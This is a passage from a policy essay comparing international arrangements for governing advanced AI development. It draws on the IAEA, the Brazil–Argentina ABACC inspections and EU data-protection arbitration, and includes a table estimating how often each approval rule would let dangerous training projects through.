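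Neither government seems ready for that. Trump has rejected "globalist regulation", and Friedman points out that China's official policy combines support for AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty and developing its own technology. MIRI's terms for leaving would be another obstacle. A departing country would have a year to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These terms would make the agreement much harder to abandon, but they would also give a government that expected it to fail even more reason not to sign.

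In 1957, governments instead accepted the much weaker IAEA. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed to let it inspect all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons programmes. An AI agency with a similar exemption for the leading countries would miss most of the danger. A decentralised agreement requires less of states than a global authority would, but more of the two strongest states than the IAEA ever has.

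### Mixed designs

Countries can regulate their own industries and inspect one another's without handing control to a central authority. Brazil and Argentina have done this with their nuclear programmes since 1991. Both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and each suspected that the other might be working on a bomb. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. The countries then founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects these plants and draws its own conclusions.

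ABACC can't punish anyone, but if one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the United Nations. ABACC has also had to work around commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its new centrifuges uncovered, and the inspectors settled for examining the pipes and equipment around them.

It is encouraging that the arrangement has lasted 35 years, but the rivalry was already fading when it began, and neither country had a bomb to give up. The United States and China would start with far more to lose. The most useful part to copy is probably inspection by both the rival country and an international agency. Each country would have its own inspectors at the other's sites, so it would not have to trust the agency, and the agency could give everyone else an assessment independent of both rivals.

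An AI agreement could leave licensing to national regulators and add a common inspectorate and an arbitration panel. A company planning a large training run would send the same evidence to its own regulator and to the inspectorate. If the regulator approved the project and the inspectorate objected within, say, two weeks, the licence would be suspended while the panel reviewed the objection. The panel would decide only whether the evidence met the agreed standard. If the host country ignored a ruling, the other members could withhold chips from it.

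The next table compares this rule with two simpler ones, assuming that the regulator, the inspectorate and the panel each miss 20% of dangerous projects and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who has to approve | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| **The national regulator alone** | 20% | 10% |
| **The regulator and the inspectorate** | 4% | 19% |
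| **The regulator, with the panel settling the inspectorate's objections** | 7% | 11% |

The panel would stop nearly two thirds of the dangerous projects that the regulator wrongly approved, while refusing very few extra safe ones. Requiring both approvals would be safer but would almost double the number of safe projects refused, which companies and their governments would resent. If a lenient regulator let through 60% of dangerous projects, 22% would get past the panel and 12% would get through double approval. Members might therefore reserve double approval for the few methods they feared most.

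As with outside reviewers, these figures are too optimistic if all three bodies rely on the same tests. The inspectorate could make their mistakes less alike by developing its own tests and keeping some of them secret from the companies.

The European Union uses this structure for data protection. The country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead in regulating it, so Ireland is responsible for several of the largest American technology companies. Other countries' regulators can object to an Irish decision, and if they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. Ireland first proposed fining the messaging service WhatsApp €30–50 million, then raised the fine to €225 million after the board intervened in 2021. In 2023 Ireland wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but did not want to fine it. The board insisted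 on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

So a common board can correct a lenient host without taking over its work. But the WhatsApp case took almost three years, even though EU members already share a law and a court and are used to obeying both. The United States and China share none of this. They would be more likely to accept the inspectorate than the panel, at least at first, because a government can still act as it likes after an unwelcome report.

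A weak inspectorate can become stronger, but often only after a failure. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led the IAEA to draw up a voluntary agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors wider access. Brazil and Argentina still haven't signed it. Members of an AI agreement could instead settle the extra powers in advance. A serious breach, or a test showing that AI systems could automate most AI research, might automatically give inspectors wider access and make the panel's rulings binding. Governments would then accept those powers before they knew whose project would face them first.
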